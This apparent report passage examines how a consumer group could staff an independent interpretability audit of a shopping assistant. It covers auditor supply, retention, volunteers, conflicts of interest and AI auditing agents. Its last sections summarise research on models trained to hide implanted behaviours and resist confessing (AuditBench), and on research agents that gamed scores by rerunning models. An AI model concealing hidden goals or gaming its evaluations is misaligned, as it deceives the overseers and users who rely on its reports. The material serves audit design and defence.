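These figures describe what people work on, not whether they are independent of the labs. A MATS graduate on Anthropic's interpretability team and one at Apollo both count towards the 80%, but only the one at Apollo could help the consumer group. MATS's statement is consistent with either 50 or 150 of the 200 working outside the labs.

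An unsigned analysis of a 2025 MATS alumni survey has a separate column for frontier labs, but its figures are inconclusive. The section that should define the outcomes is blank. The table covers 106 people who chose to respond, in groups of 4 to 20. In several groups, nearly everyone is counted as working at both a safety organisation and a frontier lab. The column may include employers that most people wouldn't call frontier labs, or respondents may have ticked more than one box.

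The analysis also contradicts itself. According to the written summary, alumni credited MATS less often with improving their skills than with giving them connections and a stronger CV, but in the table, increased skill is the most common answer.

Nathan Labenz, host of Cognitive Revolution, mentions two MATS mentors who have since joined labs, Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic and Arthur Conmy at DeepMind, as well as alumni who went to outside organisations, including Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus. MATS says 10% of its pre-2025 alumni co-founded active AI safety or security start-ups, and it counts nonprofits such as Timaeus as start-ups. Founders have an outsized effect because they create jobs for other people. Apollo and Timaeus, both on MATS's list of alumni start-ups, had 27 FTEs between them in McAleese's 2025 count.

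People also leave the labs. UK AISI says its technical staff include alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and Goodfire says its team has researchers and engineers from OpenAI and DeepMind. Someone who joins a lab after a fellowship may therefore become an outside auditor later, with more experience and possibly shares in the lab to declare.

The supply depends heavily on the share that labs hire. If they take 40% of the 25 new independent auditors each year, 15 remain outside, but if they take 70%, only seven or eight do. MATS could narrow this range by publishing how many of its interpretability fellows work at frontier labs, other companies, nonprofits and universities, and in government, one and three years after they finish. University groups could do the same for their PhD graduates.

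### Why people choose one employer over another

Job advertisements are useful evidence of what employers can offer, but not of how much applicants care about it. A researcher who accepts a job at Anthropic may want the pay, access to the models, the colleagues or a life in San Francisco, and we can't tell which from an advertisement.

Labs have an advantage in computing power and access to unreleased models. OpenAI tells applicants for its interpretability post that they can use its "unique resources". Some outside employers can compete here. UK AISI offers early access to models from several developers, ample computing power, and records of models' reasoning from multiple labs. Apollo Research argues in its *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)* advertisement that its staff can study a wider range of models than any one lab could offer, because it works with several labs.

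These outside employers get their access from the labs, which might withdraw it. The consumer group has no such access, but it doesn't need it to inspect an open-weight assistant. That work could still seem modest to a researcher who wants to study the most capable models.

A small charity may find it harder to provide colleagues. Anthropic describes its research as "big science", with one team working on a few large projects. In the advertisement, UK AISI names the head and the senior adviser of its Model Transparency team, presumably because applicants want to work with them. A charity's only auditor would have nobody to catch their mistakes. The charity could partly solve this by arranging for the auditor to spend two or three days a week with a university group or a research nonprofit.

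Outside employers emphasize their independence. Transluce argues that society can't rely on AI developers to assess their own work, and UK AISI offers freedom from product pressure. Independence is a good reason to work outside a lab if the auditor wants the public to believe the result. But people who care about safety also have good reason to join a lab. Anthropic says its interpretability work now contributes directly to safety audits of frontier models. Someone there might get a fault fixed before release, while an outside auditor might find it only after millions of people have used the model.

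A lab's interpretability team is unlikely to spend two months finding out whether another company's assistant recommends the wrong kettle, and even less likely to publish the answer. The consumer group can offer that work, which might attract someone who wants to protect shoppers or to show that an audit can work without a developer's help. It would probably appeal more as a two-month project than as a permanent job at a third of the salary.

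Labs also publish research, which makes freedom to publish less of a reason to work outside them. OpenAI's interpretability researchers publish as part of their job, Google expects conference papers and technical blog posts, and Anthropic wants people who write up their results even when they find nothing. An outside auditor may still have more control over whether an embarrassing result is published. The consumer group's contract could let the auditor publish the methods and the finding, including a finding of no favouritism, after the usual legal and factual checks.

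Location also affects who an employer can hire. UK AISI's Model Transparency team expects three days a week in person, normally in London, though the institute also offers government offices in cities such as Edinburgh and Bristol. METR's technical staff spend three to five days a week in Berkeley. Anthropic asks staff to spend at least a quarter of their time in an office and considers exceptional candidates for remote work. An open-weight audit doesn't require a particular office, so the consumer group could hire people who don't want to move, such as a parent in Leeds or an academic in Lisbon.

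About half of MATS's fellows are international, so many potential auditors need a visa. Transluce is open to sponsoring visas, Apollo can sponsor UK visas, and Anthropic sponsors visas for many but not all of its recruits. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work, although some security clearances usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK.

METR has an advantage in the US. It says it can probably sponsor an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, that is exempt from the annual cap. Nonprofit research organisations can qualify for this exemption, but a charity that mainly tests appliances might not. The consumer group could instead contract with someone who works legally from their own country.

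### Who else will want auditors

Competition is likely to increase. Transluce plans to grow from 20 employees to more than 40 within a year. If half of the new staff worked on interpretability, it would need to hire ten people for that work, equal to 40% of the year's estimated new independent auditors. METR wants to run many more evaluations than it has so far. In the US, NIST has authority to hire directly because of what it calls a severe shortage of candidates. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, CAISI also intends to bring in experts as guest researchers and through nonprofits.

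Regulation will add to this demand. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. California's auditor registry could help the consumer group find auditors, but it would also help other potential clients find them. Transluce says it is the EU AI Office's main developer of evaluations for harmful manipulation. That work takes skills close to those needed to investigate a shopping assistant, so some of the best candidates for the consumer group's audit may already be busy with regulatory work.

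Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also committed the company to embedding outside evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. METR says it has already carried out the first embedded red-teaming, in which outsiders look for weaknesses while working inside a company.

None of this necessarily means more interpretability work. An auditor can check a developer's records against its safety policy without examining the model's activations, and an embedded evaluator can spend a year testing behaviour and reading internal documents. Much depends on what evidence regulators and labs require. The job advertisements suggest interpretability is often optional. METR's evaluation job involves running models on tasks and measuring their tendencies, and NIST asks for experience in evaluating AI systems. Even UK AISI's Model Transparency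 team, which uses probes and sparse autoencoders, considers experience with white-box methods helpful but not essential for research scientists.

If regulators or labs did require interpretability, they could quickly use up the time that lead auditors have available. The central estimate is that leads outside the labs have 72 weeks a year free for audits, so six developers that each needed twelve weeks of a lead's time would take all of it. If Anthropic and OpenAI each embedded two leads full-time, they would remove about 19 of those weeks, enough for six audits like the consumer group's. This assumes the four people had an average amount of free time, and the loss would be greater if the labs chose a freelancer with half the year available.

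Well-paid audit work could also increase the supply of auditors. An academic who does no audits now might spend eight weeks on them if a developer paid, and a researcher might leave a lab to start an auditing firm. Regular commissions would also give independent auditors the practice they need to lead audits. But they wouldn't be ready to lead until well after the first Illinois audits, so for a few years the consumer group would probably face higher fees and longer waits, and it would benefit from booking its lead auditor before 2028.

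## Keeping staff and using volunteers

A lead auditor who agrees to help the consumer group may change jobs before the audit ends. Nobody seems to have published a turnover rate for interpretability staff outside the labs. The evidence consists of individual departures, several of them to other nonprofits or to government.

### Who has left and where they went

When UK AISI advertised jobs on its Model Transparency team in mid-2026, it named Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, as the team's adviser. Irving had joined the institute from DeepMind in April 2024. About two years later he announced in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a nonprofit. He called the institute his favourite job to date and planned to remain an adviser, so higher pay would probably not have kept him.

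Other researchers left at around the same time. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that members of UK AISI's alignment team had joined researchers from Timaeus to form a nonprofit called Sequent, now called Resolution. It combines theory and experiments to try to make superintelligent AI safe, and it doesn't offer audits. Timaeus had only eight staff in the employer count, so even a few departures would matter there. According to *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research*, on the secondary news site NeuronFeed, the new organisation pays more than nonprofits and academia but less than labs do when equity is included. If that is right, small nonprofits can lose staff to rich nonprofits as well as to labs.

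Joseph Bloom, who runs the Model Transparency team, made a similar move earlier. He co-founded the nonprofit Decode Research before he joined the government.

The American centre has had more trouble keeping a director. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, says that Collin Burns lost the job after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre still had no permanent leader in November and others had left, though the article doesn't say how many. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

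There is less evidence from universities. Sam Bowman's five-person AI safety group at New York University closed in 2024, two years after it began. PhD students also leave when they graduate, so even a thriving group has some turnover.

Named examples of people moving to labs are easy to find, but the four given here are too few to show whether labs hire one outside auditor in twenty each year or one in three. Besides Nicholas Carlini and Arthur Conmy, they are Prithvi Shahani and Luke Marks, whom Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs weekend research events and fellowships, lists as former participants who went to Anthropic. Apart gives no date for either move.

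Employers advertise benefits that might persuade people to stay. UK AISI gives staff five days off and an annual stipend for learning, pays for conferences and outside collaborations, and adds three paid weeks to statutory parental leave. Irving thinks its staff have gained more freedom within government as they have produced results. A charity could copy the learning time and conference travel cheaply. It is unknown whether such benefits make staff stay longer, but employers could help answer this by publishing how many technical staff leave each year and where they go.

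### Losing the lead in the middle of an audit

Even modest turnover matters to a small team. If people stay for two years on average and are equally likely to leave at any time, the chance that a particular person leaves during an eight-week audit is about 7%. For a team of four, the chance of at least one departure is 26%. With an average stay of five years, the team's chance falls to 12%.

Suppose the consumer group has a lead auditor, an independent auditor and two supervised auditors, and the lead leaves just after the team finishes questioning the assistant. Under the earlier budget, the team has done 5.5 of its twelve person-weeks, but two of the lead's three weeks remain. Those two weeks include the attempt to disprove the finding and most of the work on the report.

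The team still has its scripts, transcripts and saved activations, but it has lost the person who knew why it dropped a promising feature in week three and which of the juniors' results needed a second look. The independent auditor can take over the investigation but would then be checking their own conclusions. No remaining team member can sign the report or answer questions from the company's lawyers.

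A new lead might need a week to read the evidence and repeat the most important tests, then two more weeks to finish the audit. Few leads would have three weeks free at short notice, and ordinary recruitment would take longer than the rest of the audit.

The group can reduce the damage by requiring the auditors to keep a log from the first day. For every hypothesis, including abandoned ones, they would record what result would have refuted it and what they found. The group could also choose a reserve lead at the start and pay that person for two days' reading halfway through. It should hold back part of the original lead's fee until the report is finished, and the contract should require the lead to disclose any job talks with the company under audit.

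### Shared teams, part-time academics and fellows

The consumer group could try four arrangements that don't depend on matching lab pay.

| Arrangement | Highest level it can normally supply | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Team shared by several organisations | Lead | The team's own lead |
| University staff on part-time contracts | Lead | The academic in charge |
| Fellows on fixed terms | Supervised, or independent near the end | A paid lead |
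| Volunteers | Supervised, with rare exceptions | A paid lead |

Of these options, only a shared team could employ two leads, so that one could take over from the other. There is no obvious example of civil-society groups sharing interpretability auditors, but funders have already pooled money for research. The Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI created, awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million in 2025. In February 2026 UK AISI announced the first 60 projects and said funding from the coalition of funders had reached £27 million. A £50,000 grant would cover the consumer group's audit at civil-society rates.

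Sharing staff is harder than sharing a grant fund, because a team can't investigate everyone's complaint at once. EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* describes the EvalEval Coalition as a joint effort with Hugging Face and the University of Edinburgh. The coalition avoids the problem by sharing standards and reporting methods instead of staff. A shared audit team would need a rule for urgent cases, and its funders would need to commit for at least two years. If one of four equal funders dropped out, the others would each have to pay a third more or the team would lose staff.

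University staff can bring senior judgment without giving up their jobs. UK AISI already takes some people on secondment, which means their employer lends them out. EleutherAI has long drawn on university staff and students. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), its account of its own methods, has authors who were also at New York University, Cambridge and Brown. EleutherAI's arrangements were mostly voluntary, though, and a charity would want a contract.

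An academic who spends one day a week on audits has nearly ten working weeks a year, enough to lead three audits. But leading one takes three weeks of work, or 15 calendar weeks if the academic works only on Fridays. The contract should let academics save up days and use them in a block outside term. The contract also needs the university's agreement on who owns the results and who pays if the company sues. The arrangement is most likely to fail when a paper deadline or a student in difficulty takes up time the academic had promised to the charity.

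Fixed-term fellows have more time but less experience. Apart's fellowships last four to six months, and by November 2025 it had supported 105 fellows, who produced 22 peer-reviewed papers. Apart says each fellow costs about $5,000, plus a similar amount in free computing. A charity that wanted someone full-time would also have to pay a salary. In a six-month term, a fellow could take part in two eight-week audits, with about ten weeks left for preparation and gaps.

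A paid lead would still have to supervise the fellow. At three hours a week, this would take almost two working weeks over the six months, and the fellow would leave just as they became useful. Overlapping terms would help, because an experienced fellow could show the next one how the tools work. MATS found that some employers favour four-week work trials and would value a structured evaluation from a fellow's mentor, covering judgment and independence as well as speed. A charity could offer both, using the trial to decide whom to keep and a careful evaluation to help fellows who planned to move on.

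### What volunteers have achieved

EleutherAI is the best evidence that volunteers can do difficult AI research. It began in July 2020 as a Discord chat group that wanted to build a public equivalent of GPT-3. Most of its early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They trained GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest publicly available English language model at its release, and built a testing toolkit that many other researchers adopted. Phang and colleagues say some people with little computer science background became core contributors or led projects within weeks.

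Volunteers can start out enthusiastic, then gradually do less, deliver their part late or never deliver it. EleutherAI's *The View from 30,000 Feet* (2023) reports 28 papers in 18 months but concludes that most contributors couldn't sustain advanced research on top of a 40-hour job. Many core members had taken jobs elsewhere, and three groups had left to start their own organisations. EleutherAI therefore became a nonprofit institute, with over twenty regular contributors working full-time. It still welcomes volunteers, but it lists three paid people on its interpretability team.

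EleutherAI's first Summer of Open AI Research, in 2025, had no budget. More than 500 people applied, and EleutherAI accepted 142. The organisers were pleasantly surprised by how many stayed and expected a smaller share to stay the next year. Apart's short events are only roughly comparable. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* describes one site where the organiser and most participants had never done AI safety research.

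| | Started | Finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI summer programme, people | 142 | 99 still active | 70% |
| EleutherAI summer programme, projects | 12 | 10 still running | 83% |
| Apart event in Bogotá, people | 33 | 25 submitted a report | 76% |

These rates are good for unpaid work, but a finished project may not produce a reliable result. The EleutherAI programme led to at least four workshop papers, often after several more months of work. One described an interpretable method for reducing false statements by language models. The others covered piano music, audio compression and how models that process images handle spatial information.

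A small minority of Apart's participants produce much of the work. By November 2025 its 45 events had attracted more than 5,000 participants and produced 485 reports. The 22 peer-reviewed papers came from people who went on to its fellowship, and Apart deliberately offers further support only to the most promising participants. It counts 30 placements at other organisations, equivalent to less than 1% of participants. Apart Research later reported more than 6,000 participants and 55 events, but still 22 papers.

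### How long a volunteer audit would take

The earlier budget of twelve person-weeks was for paid people who already work together. Volunteers would probably need longer, because they have to remind themselves each week what they were doing and explain it to anyone who missed a meeting. If the work takes twice as long, the audit would take 24 person-weeks, or 960 hours. Ten volunteers who each give five hours a week would finish in about 19 weeks.

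That assumes nobody leaves. If the ten gradually fall to seven, which would roughly match the retention rate of EleutherAI's summer programme, the audit takes 23 weeks. If a lead spent half an hour a week on each of ten volunteers, that would add up to 95 hours over 19 weeks, or more than two working weeks. So a volunteer audit would save most of the wages but little of the lead's time, which is the scarcest.

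The model could be out of date before the volunteers finish. Meta released Llama 3, an open-weight model family, in April 2024. Versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 followed in July, September and December, and Llama 4 the next April. The gaps ranged from nine to 17 weeks, all shorter than the volunteer audit. A paid team could have finished its eight-week audit within any of them. Google took about 37 weeks to go from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. The volunteers could keep their copy of the old weights and complete the audit, but the finding might describe an assistant that few shoppers still used. They would then have to repeat the main tests on the new version.

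Volunteers are better suited to work that divides into small pieces, such as reading the 1,099 answers that the automatic checker flagged in the earlier example. If two volunteers independently spend three minutes each on every answer, the job takes 110 hours, and ten people could finish it in a little over two weeks. The lead auditor could then personally read the answers on which the two volunteers disagreed. If someone drops out, another volunteer can read the few answers they left without needing an explanation.

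Volunteers could also write the shopping questions. Apart says a weekend event for more than 300 people costs about $12,500. If 300 people each worked ten hours, they would provide 3,000 hours, more than six times what the whole paid audit needs. However, none of that time would go towards deciding whether a suspicious feature was the cause. Apart has used its events to create hundreds of test tasks for METR and to try out Goodfire's interpretability tools. One of its research projects produced DarkBench, which tests language models for manipulative design patterns, a subject close to what the consumer group wants to study.

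Phang and colleagues compare open research with open-source software, where many people can inspect the same code and spot mistakes. Volunteers have already used this approach on AI through the Data Provenance Initiative, a collective supported by EleutherAI that traces where training datasets came from. But accepting outside help also carries a security risk for auditors. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were slightly slow and found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program. Someone had spent more than two years winning the trust of its volunteer maintainer before planting it. Outside inspection caught the backdoor, partly by luck, but the attacker had gained access by contributing to the project, as honest volunteers do.

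EleutherAI holds nearly all its discussions in public. If the consumer group audited a shopping assistant that way, the assistant's maker could join, read the auditors' suspicions and change the product before they had finished. Shoppers might also see an accusation that the team later withdrew. The consumer group should let volunteers see the answers they are labelling but not which model produced them, and keep the hypotheses and draft report within the paid team. This would lose some of what Phang and colleagues value, including how easily people share negative results in an open group. The consumer group could publish the full log after the audit.

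### Auditors with a stake in the answer

Low pay can create conflicts of interest, because many people accept it to get a better job later. Participants in EleutherAI's summer programme said it helped them find jobs and fellowships, and Apart advertises its placements at Anthropic. An auditor who hopes to work for a company might hesitate to accuse it. Auditors also have an incentive to find fault, since exposing problems in a famous product would greatly help a young researcher's career. A blind repeat of the main test protects against both biases.

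The risk of a conflict of interest depends on who made the assistant. A volunteer who wants to work at Anthropic has little reason to protect a small company that sells kettle recommendations. But if that company built its product on Google's Gemma, a mentor at Google DeepMind shouldn't supervise the part of the audit that tests whether the bias came from the base model.

Labs also fund outside researchers. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project (*Advancing independent research on AI alignment*). If UK AISI's £27 million total includes that sum, OpenAI provided about a fifth of it. Renaissance Philanthropy, a separate organisation, helps administer the grant, which puts some distance between OpenAI and the recipients. For an audit fund, the important questions would be whether a lab can influence who receives money and whether the lab's next payment depends on this year's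 findings.

Government auditors also have conflicts of interest. UK AISI's Model Transparency team helps labs improve their evaluations and also reviews their risk assessments, so it may sometimes have to judge methods it recommended. In the US, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while supporters think the change could bring the centre influence and money. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

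Former lab employees may be unable to speak freely. Confidentiality agreements can cover training methods and unreleased research, so an auditor might recognise a suspicious pattern but be unable to say where they had seen it before. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company and could cancel their vested equity if they refused. The consumer group should ask about such agreements before it hires anyone, and the final report should use only evidence that another auditor can reproduce.

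The cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would make it harder for a lab to reward a friendly auditor with a job, and would reassure readers who can't judge the technical evidence themselves. Even where no money is involved, auditors who have just left a lab might share its assumptions and overlook the same things as its staff. Irving now thinks his time at DeepMind led him to underrate independent research, and he partly blames groupthink for the narrow range of safety work inside AI companies.

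The main objection to a strict rule is that the field can't spare the people it would exclude. UK AISI lists leaders who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and such a rule could have kept some of them out for a year or two. Burns's removal shows that a public body can lose its director within days over a connection with one lab, whatever his technical ability.

How much a restriction on former lab staff reduces the supply of auditors depends on its scope. Suppose five of the estimated 15 lead auditors left frontier labs within the past two years, one from each of five companies. A two-year ban on all outside auditing would cut the number of leads to ten and the number of audits from 24 a year to 16, if the five had as much time for audits as the average lead. A ban on auditing only a former employer would exclude one lead from an audit of any of the five companies, leaving 14. The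 narrower rule seems much better, provided auditors also disclose shares in competitors and commercial partners.

For the consumer group, that means excluding anyone who worked for the assistant's maker, the base model's developer or the appliance company in the past two years. The group could also ask its lead auditor not to join any of the three for a year after the report. A year-long restriction is a lot to ask for three weeks' work, so the group should expect to pay extra.

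## How far AI agents can replace scarce auditors

For now, AI agents mostly save the time of people who are already fairly easy to hire. In experiments from 2026, agents ran tests well but often misjudged the results. Agents cost little to run and are available day and night for a whole audit, so if they could do a lead auditor's job, the consumer group would have far less trouble finding staff.

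### How an auditing agent works

An auditing agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which are small programs. One tool might send the target model a message and return the reply, and another might list the features active on a word. The agent writes a command, and software runs it and adds the result to the text the agent processes before writing its next command.

In the consumer group's audit, the agent would start with a written brief and access to the assistant. It might ask for kettle recommendations, find the company named in three of the first five answers, and hypothesise that the assistant favours the company. It would then test this by asking about equivalent kettles with the brand names swapped. If the preference disappeared whenever the shopper mentioned a budget, the agent would narrow its hypothesis to shoppers who don't mention price, and test again. Finally,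 it would report its best hypotheses with the supporting transcripts.

The table applies this to the tasks in the earlier budget.

| Task | Agent's share | People's share |
|---|---|---|
| Agree the question and record the exact model | Record the version of every file | Decide with the client what counts as favouritism |
| Prepare the tools | Write and debug code | Confirm that the tools work on models with known answers |
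| Question the assistant, its base model and the live service | Write, send and score thousands of questions | Choose the comparison and read a sample of answers |
| Investigate the internals | Search for features and propose hypotheses | Decide which hypotheses deserve a proper test |
| Try to disprove the finding | Run and repeat the tests | Design the test most likely to show the finding is false |
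| Write the report | Assemble evidence and draft the methods | Sign the report and answer the company |

An agent could plausibly take over most of the supervised auditor's five weeks, but much less of the lead's three.

### AuditBench

AuditBench, released in February 2026, measures how often such an agent succeeds. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another promotes itself when summarising information, which is probably the closest match to an assistant that pushes one brand of kettle.

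The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described PRISM-4 as having the behaviour. They also used two kinds of training against confession. The milder kind showed the model answers that revealed nothing, and the stricter kind also penalised answers that confessed. Combining the 14 behaviours with each way of implanting them and each kind of training against confession gave 56 models.

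The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target in all thirteen set-ups and had an extra tool in twelve of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours. A second model counted the attempt as a success if any of the ten was right. The investigator made 16 attempts on each target in each set-up.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Success |
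|---|---|---|
| Helper model writes varied passages for the target to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Helper sets up varied conversations and the target writes the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Helper writes varied questions and the first words of each reply | Black-box | 51.6% |
| No extra tool | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
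| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders added little on any type of target. The most useful white-box tools were activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words, and a steering vector that pushed the target towards confessing. Even these did worse than the best black-box tools.

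How the target was trained mattered at least as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on document-trained models with the milder concealment, and in 22.2% on conversation-trained models with the stricter kind. With the best tool, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on document-trained models, but the overall rate for that tool was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the others. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve extra tools than with chat alone. The lower figures are probably a better guide for the consumer group, because a company that wanted its assistant to sell kettles would more likely train it on sample conversations than on essays about its habits.

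The agents also made poor use of good tools. In two thirds of the attempts where they could have the target continue a passage, they never did so. In attempts where the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as usual, and in half of those attempts it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. One target grew steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agents mistook this for flattery even though the summaries described it directly. Sheshadri and colleagues call this problem the tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as agents improve.

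AuditBench's scoring is lenient because an agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The benchmark also has no clean models, so it can't measure how often an agent would accuse an honest company. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether tools that help with implanted behaviours also help with ones that arise naturally. That matters here because the assistant's preference may be accidental.

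### Fewer interpretability specialists

If the agent does best with black-box tools, the consumer group may not need three people who understand activations. Someone who has designed surveys or clinical trials could plan the questions, choose the comparisons and notice when an agent's evidence doesn't support its conclusion. The group still needs the downloaded weights, because the best black-box tools don't work through an ordinary chat window.

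There are reasons not to drop the specialists altogether. A stronger investigator than Haiku might get more from white-box tools, and even Haiku sometimes benefited from them. On one document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation, chat alone succeeded in one attempt out of 16, and adding a sparse autoencoder raised that to eight. (A black-box tool got 15.)

Internal evidence can also help explain a bias. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that black-box methods do not show which components caused a behaviour. A consumer group can publish a finding of favouritism without knowing the cause, but if the company blames the test questions, it would help to show that removing one direction from the model's activations removes the preference.

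A sensible compromise is to hire a lead who is good at judging investigations and bring in an interpretability specialist for a week or two once the questioning has turned up something to explain. The lead would still need to know enough to ask whether a probe had learned to detect something other than its intended target.

### Agents that do research

Two other studies from 2026 tested agents on AI research and got very different results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one on the personas of language models and the other on TabPFN, a model for tabular data. The agents had six days and $3,000 of credit for each question, plus computing for experiments. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

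The agents did all the engineering without help. They proposed ideas close to those of the human authors, but dropped them after tests on small or invented datasets. They obtained dozens of AI reviews of their drafts. These reviews identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half their credit unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the failures recurred.

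For an auditor, the agents' most worrying failure is that they presented weak negative results as real findings. Suppose the assistant chooses between two equivalent kettles and picks the favoured company's 60% of the time. A standard statistical test would detect this bias only about one time in four with 50 questions, but over 99% of the time with 500. An agent that stopped at 50 could easily conclude that a rigged assistant was unbiased.

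However, an audit is narrower than an open research question because the client has already said what it suspects, so agents might do better at auditing than this study suggests. The study also covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported much better results in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults, including deception and flattery, in small open-weight models. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes and received a score. In all ten cases, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen.

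The agents also beat human researchers, though the comparison was uneven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the humans closed 20%. But the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

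These agents knew what was wrong and could measure whether they were fixing it. The consumer group's auditors have neither advantage. Chen and colleagues list unknown faults as a problem for their method, because agents have nothing to improve without a benchmark. Their results suggest that an agent could be very good at the measurable parts of an audit, such as improving a probe on labelled examples. If the audit found favouritism, the assistant's maker might also use agents to remove it.

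The consumer group could borrow one of their safeguards. Each agent had to describe its method in writing before it saw any result, and software prevented later changes. An auditing agent could record in the same way what it planned to test and what result would count against its hypothesis. Otherwise it could keep running tests until one supported the hypothesis. If an agent runs 20 independent tests on an honest assistant, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false sign of favouritism is 64%. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun the same model to get a better score by chance.

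### Whether juniors or seniors gain more

Interviewees told MATS that senior engineers use AI tools far more effectively than juniors. Seniors notice badly designed code and send it back, while juniors often accept it and build something that somebody else has to rewrite. Neel Nanda told Wiblin that language models are "very good at" lowering the barriers to a field for newcomers, because they perform at a junior level, but that they are poor at matching experts.

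Both views could be right. An agent may let a beginner fit a working probe in their first week, but the beginner may still be unable to tell that the probe has learned the wrong distinction. Beginners then quickly produce more work for a senior person to check. The evidence for both views is thin because MATS collected managers' impressions, mainly of engineering, and Nanda described what he had seen as a mentor and user.

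The studies tested agents working largely alone, so they don't settle how far agents can replace scarce auditors. A direct comparison could take 20 novices and 20 experienced auditors, give half of each group an agent, and have everyone judge the same models without being told which ones have hidden problems. It would need to record everyone's accuracy and the hours experts spent correcting the novices. If novices with agents matched unaided experts, the consumer group could hire far more cheaply.

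The organisations that MATS interviewed expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. That could make lead auditors scarcer later, because people learn to lead partly by doing such work on other people's audits. Employers could prevent some of that shortage by having juniors check AI agents' results instead of competing with the agents to produce them.

### When checking costs more than the agent saves

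Suppose an agent does half of the independent auditor's work on preparing tools and investigating the model's internals. The earlier budget allows three weeks for those tasks, so the agent saves 60 hours. The auditor spends 10 of those hours setting up the agent and reading its logs. The auditor then needs three hours to check each suspicion the agent reports, by asking the model new questions, comparing it with the base model and editing its activations.

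If the agent saves S hours, needs F hours of supervision and reports N suspicions that each take c hours to check, the net saving is S − F − cN. This falls to zero when N = (S − F)/c. Here S = 60, F = 10 and c = 3, so the agent stops saving time at about 17 suspicions.

A supervised auditor could raise that limit by sorting the suspicions first. If the supervised auditor spends half an hour repeating each of the agent's tests, and a fifth of the suspicions hold up, the independent auditor's checking time falls to an average of 0.6 hours per suspicion, and the break-even point rises to about 83 suspicions.

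| Suspicions reported | Independent auditor's hours saved, no sorting | Hours saved with sorting | Junior's hours spent sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 44 | 5 |
| 20 | −10 | 38 | 10 |
| 50 | −100 | 20 | 25 |
| 100 | −250 | −10 | 50 |

AuditBench's agent produced ten guesses per attempt, so a single attempt would save time even without sorting. But one attempt often isn't enough. With chat alone, the agent spotted the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 17 of 64 attempts. At that rate, five independent attempts would have a 79% chance of finding it, but could produce 50 different guesses. The consumer group should get fewer, because it can tell the agent to look only for favouritism towards one company.

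Computers can do some of the sorting. Sheshadri and colleagues had a program scan 11,060 of their agent's transcripts for faults they hadn't planned. It led them to an error in their training data that had taught some models to write the user's next message as well as their own. The other possible faults it flagged recurred in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 repeats, so the researchers could reasonably set them aside. An auditor has to be more careful, because if the assistant steers only one shopping answer in a thousand, a real case would usually fail to recur too and would be discarded.

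Cheaper agents would make little difference. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent's use of the model and $150 an hour for a human researcher. At those rates, a three-hour check by a researcher costs as much as 112 hours of the agent's time. The group would gain more from an agent that raised fewer false suspicions than from one that ran twice as long.

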